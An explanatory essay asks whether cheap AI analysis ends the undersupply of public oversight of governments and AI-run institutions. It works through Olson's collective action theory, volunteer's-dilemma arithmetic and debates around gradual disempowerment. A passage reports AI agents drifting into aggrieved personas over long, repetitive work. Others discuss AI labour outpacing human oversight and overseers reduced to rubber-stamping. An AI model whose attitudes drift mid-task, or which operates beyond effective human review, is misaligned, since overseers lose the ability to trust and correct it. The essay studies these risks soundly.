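# Does cheap AI analysis end the undersupply of collective oversight?

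## What collective oversight is and why too little of it is supplied

Collective oversight is the public's ability to see what powerful institutions and systems do, and to correct it. Traditionally these were governments and companies, but they now include systems in which AI makes decisions that officials or managers used to make. Citizens do a little of the oversight themselves, when they complain or vote, and leave most of it to the press, auditors, courts and regulators.

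Economists would call this work a public good, like street lighting or national defence, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay for it. People tend to underfund such goods even when they want them.

Suppose a city of one million residents uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, to award and manage its contracts. On one contract the city overpays by $5 million, or $5 per resident. An investigation that finds and explains the overcharge costs $50,000 in human labour, or five cents per resident if split evenly. If the city then recovers the money, the residents together gain a hundred times what the investigation cost them. Every resident should want the investigation on those terms, but it does not follow that anyone will pay for it.

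### Why people leave the bill to others

The modern theory of public goods starts from an article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1954. *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (Pickhardt 2009) revisits that article. Samuelson described goods that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, a property economists now call non-rivalry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* adds a second property, non-excludability, which Richard Musgrave introduced a few years after Samuelson's article. A good is non-excludable if nobody can keep others from benefiting from it. For example, a man who pays for a streetlight cannot stop his neighbour from walking home by its light.

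Honest contracting passes both tests. The $5 million refund fits slightly less well, since money that the city spends on a bridge cannot also go to a school, but the city cannot sensibly withhold the benefit from residents who gave nothing to the investigation. The investigators could keep their report secret and sell it, perhaps to a rival bidder, so the finding can be a private good even though the correction is a public one.

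The Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with two people, Bob and Sally, and a radio station that is worth 100 to each of them and costs 150 to build. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gets 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he gets 0 instead of losing 50. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built, though both would have preferred to share the cost. This is the free-rider problem. Each person gains by letting others pay, so too little of the good is supplied, or none at all.

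Charging people according to what they say the good is worth to them fails because it gives them a reason to understate its value. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's article on this point: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". A resident who expects a bill in proportion to her stated interest in honest contracts will claim not to care about them.

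Samuelson was writing about public spending, and the economist Mancur Olson extended the argument to groups of every kind. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) includes "the citizens' common interest in good government" among its opening examples. Olson's main result is that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing the amount of the good that would suit its members best. He gives three cumulative reasons. First, each member of a larger group gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, and so has less to gain by acting. Second, it is less likely that any member or small group of members would gain enough to bear the cost for the rest. Third, the cost of organising rises with the number of people.

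All three apply to the city. A resident who paid for the investigation alone would spend $50,000 to get $5 back. If a resident refused to contribute five cents, the fund would shrink by only a millionth, so nobody would notice and withdraw in response. Collecting the money could easily cost more than five cents per person. Olson's strongest evidence is that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism. Large groups get their public goods through compulsion, or through a separate reward that goes only to those who contribute.

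Elections alone do not fix this. A citizen's vote almost never decides who governs, so whatever she learns about contracting is very unlikely to change how the city runs. Yet she alone gives up the hours it takes to learn it.

Some oversight still gets supplied, but the theory predicts less of it than people would choose if everyone who benefits shared the cost. Cities pay auditors out of taxes. Newspapers have long funded investigations with money that readers and advertisers spend for other reasons, much as Olson thought that big lobbies live on the services they sell to their members. Some people also work for the common good without any reward, and the Encyclopedia notes that experiments on public goods challenge the standard analysis to some extent. Taxes are the usual remedy for undersupply, but the government that levies the tax and sets the auditor's budget is often the institution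 the auditor is supposed to watch, a problem that doesn't arise with streetlights.

### The four stages of oversight

"Watching the government" covers several jobs, which different people do and which AI may affect very differently.

| Stage | What it involves | Who does it today | In the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing that something may be wrong | Whistleblowers, auditors, reporters, residents who complain | A payment looks high beside those on similar contracts |
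| Interpretation | Working out what happened, why, and whether it breaks a rule or harms someone | Audit offices, inspectors, investigative reporters, expert witnesses | An accountant traces the $5 million and compares it with the contract |
| Deliberation | People deciding together whether it matters and what to do | Councils, parliaments, juries, voters | The council argues over whether to sue the contractor or settle |
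| Sanction | The act that corrects or punishes | Courts, regulators, ministers, managers, voters | A court orders repayment, or the city changes how its agents approve invoices |

The $50,000 covers only the first two stages. Council time and lawyers' fees are extra, and their share of the total cost matters a good deal to the dispute over AI.

The division is close to a standard one. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's three elements are information, debate and consequences. Debate matches deliberation fairly well, and consequences match sanction.

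The first element fits less neatly. Bovens starts from an actor who owes an account and gives one, but a contractor who has overcharged a city has good reason to keep quiet until somebody notices. There is also reason to divide the information stage in two. Olsen's (2015) definition, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes establishing facts, assigning causes and responsibility, and applying standards to conduct, which are separate tasks. A simple program can flag a thousand odd payments overnight, but an accountant may then need a week to find out that one of them was legitimate.

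Bovens also insists that open records are necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because they oblige nobody in particular to examine them. Ombudsmen and audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements, but they usually cannot enforce their recommendations. Parliament has to press the minister, who has to press the head of the agency, and the matter can be dropped at any stage. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The sanction need not be imposed, because officials who expect a bad verdict often change course beforehand.

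He gives an example that either side of the argument about AI could use. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain published their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on them, but head teachers felt increasingly obliged to account for themselves in public. So publication changed behaviour to some degree without many attentive readers, although a feeling of obligation is weaker evidence of its effect than better schools would be.

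AI agents complicate an old problem that Bovens discusses as "many hands". So many people touch a decision in a large organisation that outsiders struggle to tell who is answerable for it. In the city, one agent may have drafted the tender, another scored the bids and a third approved the invoices, under settings that an official chose two years ago and has since forgotten. Nobody can usefully fine or dismiss an agent, so the forum has to hold the city or the contractor liable as an organisation, or find the person whose choice mattered. Finding that person requires a good deal of interpretation before the forum can impose any sanction.

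### What has become cheap

AI analysis is the use of AI systems to read, check, summarise and explain records, code, decisions or events. It applies most directly to detection and interpretation. AI providers, the companies that train and run the models, generally charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word.

The price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. That measurement is better evidence of the trend than of current prices, because it is two years old and concerns a far weaker model than an investigator would choose now.

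The price of a completed task has not tracked the price per token. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and agents open the same files repeatedly, run checks and start again when a check fails. The customer pays for all those tokens. If the price per token falls by nine tenths but the job uses twenty times as many tokens, the job costs twice what it did. Token prices alone therefore don't show what an audit costs, though the customer may be getting far better work for the money.

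Suppose the city's contract files run to 200,000 pages, or about 100 million tokens, and a capable model costs $5 per million tokens. Reading everything once then costs $500. An agent that cross-checks invoices against contracts, and processes twenty times as many tokens, costs $10,000. Both sums are well below $50,000, but neither includes the wages of someone to check the agent's work.

Cheaper analysis also makes more oversight worth having. The city has little reason to spend $50,000 investigating a $20,000 overcharge, unless it wants to deter other contractors, but it has good reason to spend $500. Cheap analysis therefore raises both the amount of oversight that people would choose to buy together and the amount they are likely to get, and the gap between the two need not close. Olson touched on this in a footnote about goods so cheap that one member of a group would gain by buying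 them for everybody. He thought such cases too rare to matter, and added that even then a large group would get only a tiny fraction of the best amount.

### Why the answer matters

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them, even without a sudden AI takeover. On this account, people keep large institutions roughly in line with their interests in two ways. They act explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and they have implicit influence because states and firms cannot function without human labour, taxes and cooperation. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted. As implicit influence weakens, people have to rely more on explicit action, but they cannot vote or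 sue over conduct that they never find out about. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that closer supervision would be enough, since AI labour is likely to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for humans to oversee. Their argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of anything that has already happened, but if it is even partly right, a chronic shortage of oversight becomes more dangerous as AI spreads.

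One view is that cheap AI analysis ends the undersupply of collective oversight, or soon will, because the free-rider problem matters only when the work is expensive. Once a single resident, a local reporter or a small charity can examine the city's contracts for the price of a meal, it no longer matters that the other residents do nothing. The opposing view is that analysis stops being scarce, but people's attention and the power to act on a finding do not. On this view, oversight also comes to depend on AI systems and the companies that make them, and the contractor can use the same cheap tools to make an overcharge harder to find.

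## The case that cheap analysis ends the free-rider problem

A resident who wanted to monitor her city government would have to read council minutes, compare invoices and look up who owns each contractor, and hardly anyone does. Andy Hall (2026), a political economist at Stanford University, argues in *Building Political Superintelligence* that AI could take over most of this work. The printing press made information cheap, and he thinks AI is doing the same for the intelligence needed to find, analyse and understand it.

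Hall wants every citizen to have an AI delegate, an agent that works for one person. It could follow council and school board meetings and flag the decisions that affect her. It could also track what her representatives do between elections and file comments when a regulator asks for them. Voters have little time for any of this today, which in his account leaves representatives free to serve special interests, grandstand or get lazy.

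Some jobs on Hall's list have a purely private reward, such as claiming benefits that a person is eligible for but never applied for. These jobs could provide the separate reward that Olson thought could get members of a large group to contribute. If a resident subscribes to a delegate because it found her a $600 housing benefit, she has already paid for an agent that can also read the council's minutes, perhaps for a few cents more. Hall doesn't make this argument, but it may be the best reason to expect people to pay for delegates that also watch the government.

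A reporter who suspects an overcharge also wants to know who chose the contractor and what they stood to gain, which minutes may not show. In *Design sketches* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, describes a tool for this kind of open-source intelligence, which means investigation based mainly on public information. A reader would click on a reported decision and get about a page of notes on the likely incentives behind it. The tool would draw on a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations. An analysis engine would compare each news story with the database and draw new inferences, and a summariser would pick out the points worth reading.

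Professional investigators already do this kind of analysis, but it takes so long that most news coverage doesn't include it. Large organisations and intelligence agencies can afford it, and Forethought expects automation to narrow that gap. Forethought also expects manipulation to get harder once many people can see similar analyses. These are design ideas, and Forethought reports no test of a finished system, but much of the information such a system would need is already public, including financial disclosures and organisational structures.

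Economists call costs like these transaction costs, meaning what people spend on making and policing a deal, on top of the price of the thing they are buying. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues list monitoring compliance among them, alongside learning prices, negotiating terms and writing contracts. They think AI agents could do all of these at very low marginal cost, meaning the cost of doing the job one more time. An agent can also keep watching for months and try again after repeated failures, so people may attempt things they would never have considered before, such as auditing a road contract.

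Shahidi and colleagues write about markets, where whoever pays for monitoring usually gets the benefit, so their argument supports the claim that monitoring gets cheap but doesn't address free-riding. Optimists should also be cautious because, as Shahidi and colleagues recall, many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making it easy to compare them, and that largely didn't happen.

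### Organising a million people

Suppose that the investigation still costs $50,000. The city's million residents could buy it for five cents each if they could agree to split the cost. Séb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make deals like this for them. Krier leads a policy team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy. Bargaining among thousands of people has always been hard, so governments step in with blunt rules. Krier thinks that personal agents would change this because they could act on their owners' preferences and negotiate in a split second.

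In one of Krier's examples, a factory proposes to increase its emissions. The AI agents of 10,000 nearby residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and announce a single price for accepting the pollution. "They solve the collective action problem instantly," he writes. He would also have agents audit public spending and watch for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

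It is less clear that fast bargaining would raise the money for the city's investigation. Suppose the agents draft a contract in which each resident pays five cents, but only if all one million sign. Nobody can free-ride on that contract, because anyone who refuses stops the investigation and loses $5. But one stubborn resident, or one whose agent is switched off, would also stop it. If the contract needs only 900,000 signatures, each resident can hope that enough others will sign, so she is again tempted not to.

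Krier discusses a similar problem, in which homeowners hold out for absurd prices when a developer wants to build near them. He suggests that they join a voluntary bargaining club whose rules make it in their interest to be honest, since an owner who exaggerates her price risks losing the sale. That risk doesn't deter a resident who pretends not to care about honest contracts, because she gets her $5 anyway if the others pay. So the agents could remove the cost of collecting five cents from a million people, which Olson counted among the obstacles facing large groups, but each resident would still have a reason not to contribute.

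### The volunteer's dilemma

A simpler version of the optimists' case needs no coalition. If an audit is cheap enough, one resident can buy it for everybody. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this situation as a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person volunteers, but everyone would prefer that person to be somebody else. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) gives the standard solution, which takes only a little algebra.

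Each of N residents gains b if at least one of them pays c for an audit, and nothing if nobody does. They decide at the same time, without consulting each other. If several pay, each pays the full c.

Suppose first that c is greater than b. Then nobody pays, because a resident who pays ends up below zero, at b − c, while one who does nothing never does.

Now suppose that c is less than b. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody would gain by changing course alone. If nobody paid, any one resident would gain by paying, and if everyone paid, any one resident could save the money by holding back, so neither is an equilibrium. There are equilibria in which exactly one resident pays, but a million strangers have no obvious way to agree on who it should be. The usual approach is to look for the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each resident pays with the same probability, p.

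To find p, compare the two choices. A resident who pays gets b − c for certain. A resident who holds back gets b unless all of the other N − 1 residents hold back too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). She is willing to leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to her on average:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

Cancelling b from both sides and dividing by b gives:

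(1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b

So each resident faces a chance of c/b that everyone else holds back. The audit fails to happen only if she holds back as well, which makes N people instead of N − 1. The chance of that is (1 − p)^N, and raising both sides of the last equation to the power N/(N−1) gives:

Chance that nobody pays = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

With a million residents the exponent is 1.000001, so the chance is almost exactly c/b. The expected number of volunteers, N × p, is about ln(b/c) in a large population, where ln is the natural logarithm.

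In the city, b is $5, each resident's share of the $5 million that the city would recover.

| Cost of an audit | c/b | Chance that no resident pays | Expected number of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 0 |
| $500 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| $2.50 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.7 |
| $1 | 0.2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 5 cents | 0.01 | 1% | 4.6 |

Cutting the price of an audit by 99%, from $50,000 to $500, doesn't change any resident's decision, because she would gain only $5 from it herself, even though it is worth $5 million to the city. The price has to fall by more than 99.99%, to below $5, before she has a selfish reason to pay. Each further cut makes an audit more likely. At $1, there is about a one in five chance that no audit happens. At five cents, the chance is one in a hundred, and the city can expect four or five audits of the same contract.

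The 99% fall in price may still matter, because some parties have more than $5 at stake. A newspaper might expect a good story to bring in more than $500 in subscriptions. A losing bidder might hope to win the contract if the city reopens it. A bidder who values that chance at $20,000 will pay for a $500 audit but not a $50,000 one, and one such payer is enough. But residents can't fully rely on the bidder, because it only looks at contracts it wanted and may use what it finds to extract a quiet settlement.

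Diekmann pointed out that the mixed equilibrium of his game gives players very low payoffs, no better than what they could guarantee themselves. In the city, that guaranteed amount is b − c, which a resident gets by always paying. If an audit is worth $5 to her, she can expect only ten cents when it costs $4.90, but $4.95 when it costs five cents. Across a million residents, free-riding costs the city about $1 million when an audit costs $1 and about $50,000 when it costs five cents. Residents are always tempted to leave the work to others, so "ending" the problem here can mean at most that free-riding does less damage as the price falls.

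Olson's result that larger groups do worse also holds, but the effect is much weaker. When c/b is 0.2, the audit fails 4% of the time with two residents, 17% with ten and 20% with a million, and the failure rate barely rises after that. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) similarly found that as the number of passers-by who could rescue an injured person grew, the chance of a rescue levelled off at a fixed value.

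This argument depends on each person's benefit, b, staying the same as the group grows. If a national government overpays by $5 million in a country of 100 million people, each citizen loses five cents, so she gains nothing by paying for an audit, even if it costs only five cents. Cheap analysis therefore helps most where the harm to each person is large compared with the cost of finding it. It helps more when a city overcharges every household for water than when there is a small fraud in a national defence budget.

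### How people behave in experiments

People volunteer more than the formula predicts, which supports the optimists' case. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. Groups ranged from three to about a hundred people.

In the groups of about a hundred, 21% of people volunteered at the lower cost and 18% at the higher one, whereas the formula predicts fewer than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while groups of three often had none. There was only one group of about a hundred at each cost, so the fact that it had a volunteer is weak evidence, but the roughly one hundred separate decisions within it are hard to reconcile with the formula. According to Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, this fits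 the wider experimental record, in which individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but researchers have typically failed to find that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteers.

In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) studied why people volunteer. They told groups of two to eight people that everyone had received a $10 bonus except one unlucky member. If somebody gave up $1, the unlucky member would get $9. In other sessions, the volunteer gave up $4 and the unlucky member got $6. Only the first volunteer would pay. People had 30 seconds and could volunteer at the first possible instant, at the last one, or at some point in between.

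Someone who only wanted the unlucky person to get the money had good reason to wait until the last moment, in case another member paid. Between 15% and 36% of people volunteered immediately, which suggests they wanted to be the one who helped. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude there are enough such people to overcome free-riding, unless a task needs very widespread participation. They think this helps to explain Wikipedia and Linux, which unpaid volunteers write.

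No resident would buy the $500 audit for the sake of her own $5, but the volunteers in this experiment gave up money and got none back. A city of a million people needs only one such volunteer, perhaps a retired accountant who likes reading contracts and can spare $500. Very few people could spend $50,000 that way. But volunteering in the experiment cost at most $4, and even in that range a higher cost put people off. When the researchers announced the names of those who paid, the share who volunteered at once fell from 36% at $1 to 19% at $4. We can only guess how many would volunteer at $500.

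Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, tries to bring the model closer to this behaviour by assuming that people somewhat dislike ambiguity, meaning unknown odds. In that version, large groups contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do, and someone is certain to provide the good. Some watchdogs do behave like constant volunteers, such as the resident who has attended every planning meeting for ten years.

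### What the calculation takes for granted

In the volunteer's dilemma, one good analysis serves everyone. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called goods like this "best-shot" goods, because the group's benefit depends on its single best contribution, not on the total. Investigations fit this description well, unlike boycotts and elections. If one resident proves that the city overpaid, the rest don't need to prove it again.

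But audits differ in depth, and a resident with $5 at stake won't buy a thorough one that costs $50. In Ginzburg's model of a similar problem, voters choose how much effort to spend looking for a fact. More effort gives a better chance of finding it, and whoever finds it passes it on through a social network. As the network grows, each voter has more people to learn from but also more reason to leave the searching to them.

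The net effect depends on how hard the fact is to find. For some facts, a search that succeeds usually succeeds early, so little is lost when each voter searches less, and better-connected voters end up knowing more. Other facts tend to turn up only after long effort. Better-connected voters end up knowing less about these, because too few people search for long enough. Ginzburg gives how a politician voted as an example of the first kind and whether the politician is corrupt as an example of the second.

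In this model, when AI makes searching easier, voters behave as if they valued the answer more, so a larger share of them end up informed about both easy and hard facts. But if AI delegates also share findings more widely, they act like a bigger network, and people may search less for the facts that are hardest to find. It is unclear which effect is larger in practice. The model also assumes that a successful search establishes the truth with certainty, which investigations of corruption rarely do.

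The residents in the volunteer's dilemma know that the audit will save them $5 each, but real residents don't know which contracts hide an overcharge. If one contract in a hundred does, auditing a random contract is worth only five cents to each resident on average, so nobody has a selfish reason to pay five cents for it. If a cheap first pass by a program narrows the hundred contracts down to five suspicious ones, including the bad one, auditing one of the five is worth $1 to each resident on average.

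The expected benefit is smaller still if the audit might be wrong, or if people might not believe it or act on it. If only half of all correct findings lead to repayment, that $1 becomes 50 cents. The resident also has to spend time setting up the audit and reading the result, and most people value fifteen minutes at far more than five cents. The lowest prices in the table therefore apply better to a delegate that works unprompted than to a resident typing questions into a chatbot.

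Optimists admit that the analysis may be wrong. Hall had an AI system recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals, and it matched professional advisers quite well. But small changes to a proposal's wording easily flipped the recommendation, which should worry anyone whose delegate reads documents that a contractor wrote. When his team gave agents repetitive, grinding work, the agents also took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists more often. Hall doesn't think they were conscious or rebelling, but he worries that an agent's attitudes can shift over a long job. Reading invoices for a year would be that kind of job. He adds that the companies that build the models control the delegates. He treats all three as design problems that researchers can solve through low-stakes experiments.

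Forethought worries that AI analysis will create false confidence. AI can easily produce plausible theories about why a company acted as it did, but it is hard to know which theory is right, and sometimes impossible because much of the relevant information is private, often in the cases that matter most. Forethought also fears that whoever can afford the most computing will get the best analysis and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Its best guess is still that such tools would do more good than harm, though it says people should revisit that judgement.

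It also predicts that governments, companies and other organisations will be the main users at first, because the tools may need a lot of time and computing power. Ordinary people would benefit indirectly, for instance through better news articles. This is far from Hall's delegate for every citizen, but it is consistent with the volunteer's dilemma, since one newspaper with a good tool may be enough for a whole city.

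Even a correct audit can get lost among bad ones. Shahidi and colleagues warn of congestion, as when AI-written job applications flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. A city audit office could have the same trouble with complaints that cost five cents each to write. The formula includes only what the buyer pays for an extra audit and omits the time someone else must spend checking a false accusation. Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect of agents on welfare as an empirical question.

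The city must also act on what the audit finds before anyone gets $5 back. Hall accepts that many political problems come from conflicts over values, which more intelligence can't settle. When he asked AI agents with different goals to govern themselves in one experiment, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing of substance done. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, goes further than Hall in imagining agents that vote for their owners, but it also warns that people form political views by arguing with each other, and that those who leave the arguing to a proxy may lose the habit.

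Krier's biggest concession is that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights, such as whether a factory has a right to pollute or its neighbours have a right to clean air. Somebody has to decide that first. Poor residents might also sell their rights cheaply because they need the money. Some people might not be able to afford a good agent, so he suggests that governments or charities pay for basic ones. Courts would still have to enforce the deals.

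He also takes up an argument he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu, that people who hold political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Krier answers that open records and automated audits make abuse riskier for a government. They probably do where the government has to fear voters or judges. But in the city, the council that would have to sue the contractor may have approved the overcharge itself.

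## The case that the shortage moves elsewhere

Suppose an audit costing a few dollars proves that the council approved the $5 million overcharge, and every resident reads it. The council still has to decide whether to act. Sceptics doubt that it will. They think governments have listened to citizens largely because they needed them, and that better information doesn't make governments need their citizens.

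Kulveit and colleagues base this view on history. States have relied on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, so rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a willing army had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. They argue that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations. Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that democracy came from competitive pressure and owed little to moral enlightenment.

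Their example of a government without that need is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It collects little from its citizens, so it can ignore most of them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position. The comparison is suggestive, but oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is one, though it also kept taxing its workers and so still needed them.

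Governments also rely on clerks, judges and soldiers, who can question an order or refuse it. A city procurement clerk who objects to an inflated invoice can delay it or call a reporter. An AI agent that approves invoices could also report the problem, but only if the council lets it. So the automation that makes outside analysis cheap may also remove some of the insiders who used to detect wrongdoing at no extra cost.

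A resident with a perfect audit can still vote, sue or protest, even if the city no longer needs anything from her. Voting might be enough, since an election can remove even a government that doesn't depend on anyone's labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive but to matter less, because politicians will ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. They give no example of this happening, although this is the step in their argument where one matters most.

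### What Kulveit and colleagues say about AI oversight

Their paper also supports some of what the optimists want. It recommends AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests and can keep up with institutions that have replaced their human staff. It would also require that people be able to understand AI systems, or at least their outputs. And it proposes measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the complexity of new laws. Cheap AI analysis would help compile such figures.

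But the paper gives reasons to doubt that any of this would be enough. If AI decisions are too complex for people to review unaided, the review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". Kulveit and colleagues say that rules limiting AI or requiring human oversight would only be stopgaps. The more money such a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind its rivals. The researchers also doubt that simply giving people more influence would help. A direct democracy might serve its citizens badly in the long run if AI-made culture had changed what they asked for.

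The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the paper's diagnosis but has even less faith in its remedies. If measurement turns up a problem, he asks, "then what do you do about it?" He also imagines a human overseer who has to approve an AI system's decisions. She doesn't understand what is happening, knows her judgement is worse than the system's, and expects to lose her job if she slows things down, so she will probably approve everything. Mowshowitz still expects people to try most of the paper's proposals, and thinks the situation would be more hopeless without them.

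### If everyone had a delegate

The optimists' best answer is to give everyone an AI delegate. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, assumes that everyone already has one and that every delegate is loyal to its owner. He thinks these delegates would help a little but wouldn't solve the problem.

He begins by observing that companies and states have goals of their own, as people do. For illustration, he supposes that people hold 60% of the power to shape events, companies 20% and states 20%. Anyone who thinks only people will get AI representatives has to explain how individuals will get powerful AI while the organisations that spend the most on it go without. If companies and states do get representatives, theirs will probably be much stronger, because they can pay for more computing.

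Kulveit thinks AI increases the advantage a large company already has over a person suing it. The company can hire better lawyers, but both sides still rely on human thinking, and sometimes the company can do no better than the cleverest person working on its case. A clever opponent can beat that person. She has much less chance if she uses a cheap model and the company runs the best one available for as long as it likes.

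Companies also think badly today because they have to spread their thinking across many people. Information gets lost between departments, and decisions wait for somebody to make them. AI would remove much of this disadvantage. Kulveit bets that it would be easier to "upload Google" than to upload an individual person.

Now suppose the company's models are no better than anyone else's, but it has more of them. Those models can share information freely and follow one strategy. The residents' delegates serve a million people who want different things, so they face a collective action problem, much as the residents did. Kulveit concludes that delegates alone are not enough, and that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

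He admits that the outcome is uncertain, because nobody has a good theory of bargaining between parties of very different intelligence. His research group at Charles University in Prague tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. He also sketches a second objection, that culture shapes what people want, so a delegate could faithfully pursue preferences that somebody else's AI had planted.

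The coordination step does less damage to oversight than to Kulveit's wider subject. One good audit serves all the residents, so their delegates can find the overcharge without coordinating. They need to coordinate later to put pressure on the council, and the contractor then has an advantage because it has a single strategy.

His own paper also describes a problem with his remedy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to correct the economy shifts the burden onto the state, because people then depend more on it continuing to serve their interests. A state that empowers its citizens is itself a public good, and people have to oversee it too.

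### Replies to Kulveit

One commenter on *Individual AI representatives* answered that delegates with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't have all the advantage. Krier similarly claims that agents could form a coalition in a nanosecond. The commenter's argument depends heavily on the delegates sharing values. The residents all want their $5 back, but some may work for the contractor, and others may prefer a quick settlement to three years in court.

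Another commenter agreed with Kulveit and proposed a different design. The government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI, and the AIs would debate under fixed rules, like a legislature as large as the population. Without such a system, the commenter expected the rich to pull ahead, along with anyone reckless enough to let an AI act unsupervised, so the government would have to ban private competitors. A third commenter thought the rich would win even if all the advisers were equally intelligent, because some profitable strategies are open only to people who already have capital.

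In an online discussion of the paper, Duvenaud said he wasn't certain that loyal delegates would fail. He thinks the outcome depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make threats they can't take back, while the weaker ones refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trap.

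A more general objection is that the people in charge have no reason to let any of this happen. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, accepts that many of the oversight problems are real but suggests that giving each person an AI to represent their political interests could fix them. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to notice and respond. Its author finds it hard to see how presidents and chief executives could lose control of AI systems that do what they want, and expects power to concentrate in a few hands instead.

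Kulveit replied that the AI systems inside an institution will serve the institution, and that the person nominally in charge often serves it too. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money in His Majesty's name, but the king has little say over it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through force rather than slow drift. One was executed, another was deposed, and their successors heeded the warning.

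Which of them is right matters less for collective oversight, because an ordinary resident with a good audit has about the same small chance of getting her money back whether a few dozen people control the government's AI or nobody does.

### Three separate objections

The optimists need four things to be true: analysis has to be cheap enough for somebody to buy, it has to stay cheap when the other side responds, its findings have to be right, and someone with the power to act on them has to do so. Sceptics usually make several objections at once, so it is easy to miss that they dispute a different condition with each one.

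**Attention and authority stay scarce.** This objection assumes that a finding changes nothing until somebody in a position to act takes it up, and that AI gives such people neither more time nor more willingness. Suppose that the city's contracts contain 1,000 overcharges a year. Somebody notices 20% of them and correctly works out what happened in half of those. The council takes up half of the proven cases, and 40% of the cases it takes up end in repayment or some other sanction:

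1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 corrected

If AI made detection and interpretation perfect, the result would be:

1,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200 corrected

The city would correct ten times as many overcharges and still miss 800. That is a large improvement, so in this form the objection only weakens the optimists' case. But the second calculation assumes that the council would still take up half of all proven cases after they rise from 100 to 1,000. If the council and the courts have time to resolve only 20 cases a year, the number of corrected overcharges stays at 20. The city would still gain a little, because it could pick the 20 largest.

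The objection succeeds if the council never acts, because the last number in the calculation is then zero and even perfect analysis corrects nothing. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about need is a reason to fear that this number will fall over time. A lack of attention does less harm than a lack of authority, because one prosecutor who reads the audit may be enough. Inattention matters more when the only available sanction is voting the council out, because that takes many readers.

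**Hiding information gets cheaper too.** The sceptics assume that AI makes records cheap to produce as well as to read, and that people with something to hide will take advantage of this. In the earlier example, reading the city's 200,000 pages of contract files cost $500. If the contractor uses AI to pad them out to 20 million pages of plausible paperwork, reading them costs $50,000, as much as the human investigation did.

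The padding would cost the contractor about $50,000 at the same price per token, or several times that if the provider charges more for model-generated text. But the contractor has $5 million at stake, while each resident has $5, so Olson's account of why small groups beat large ones applies unchanged.

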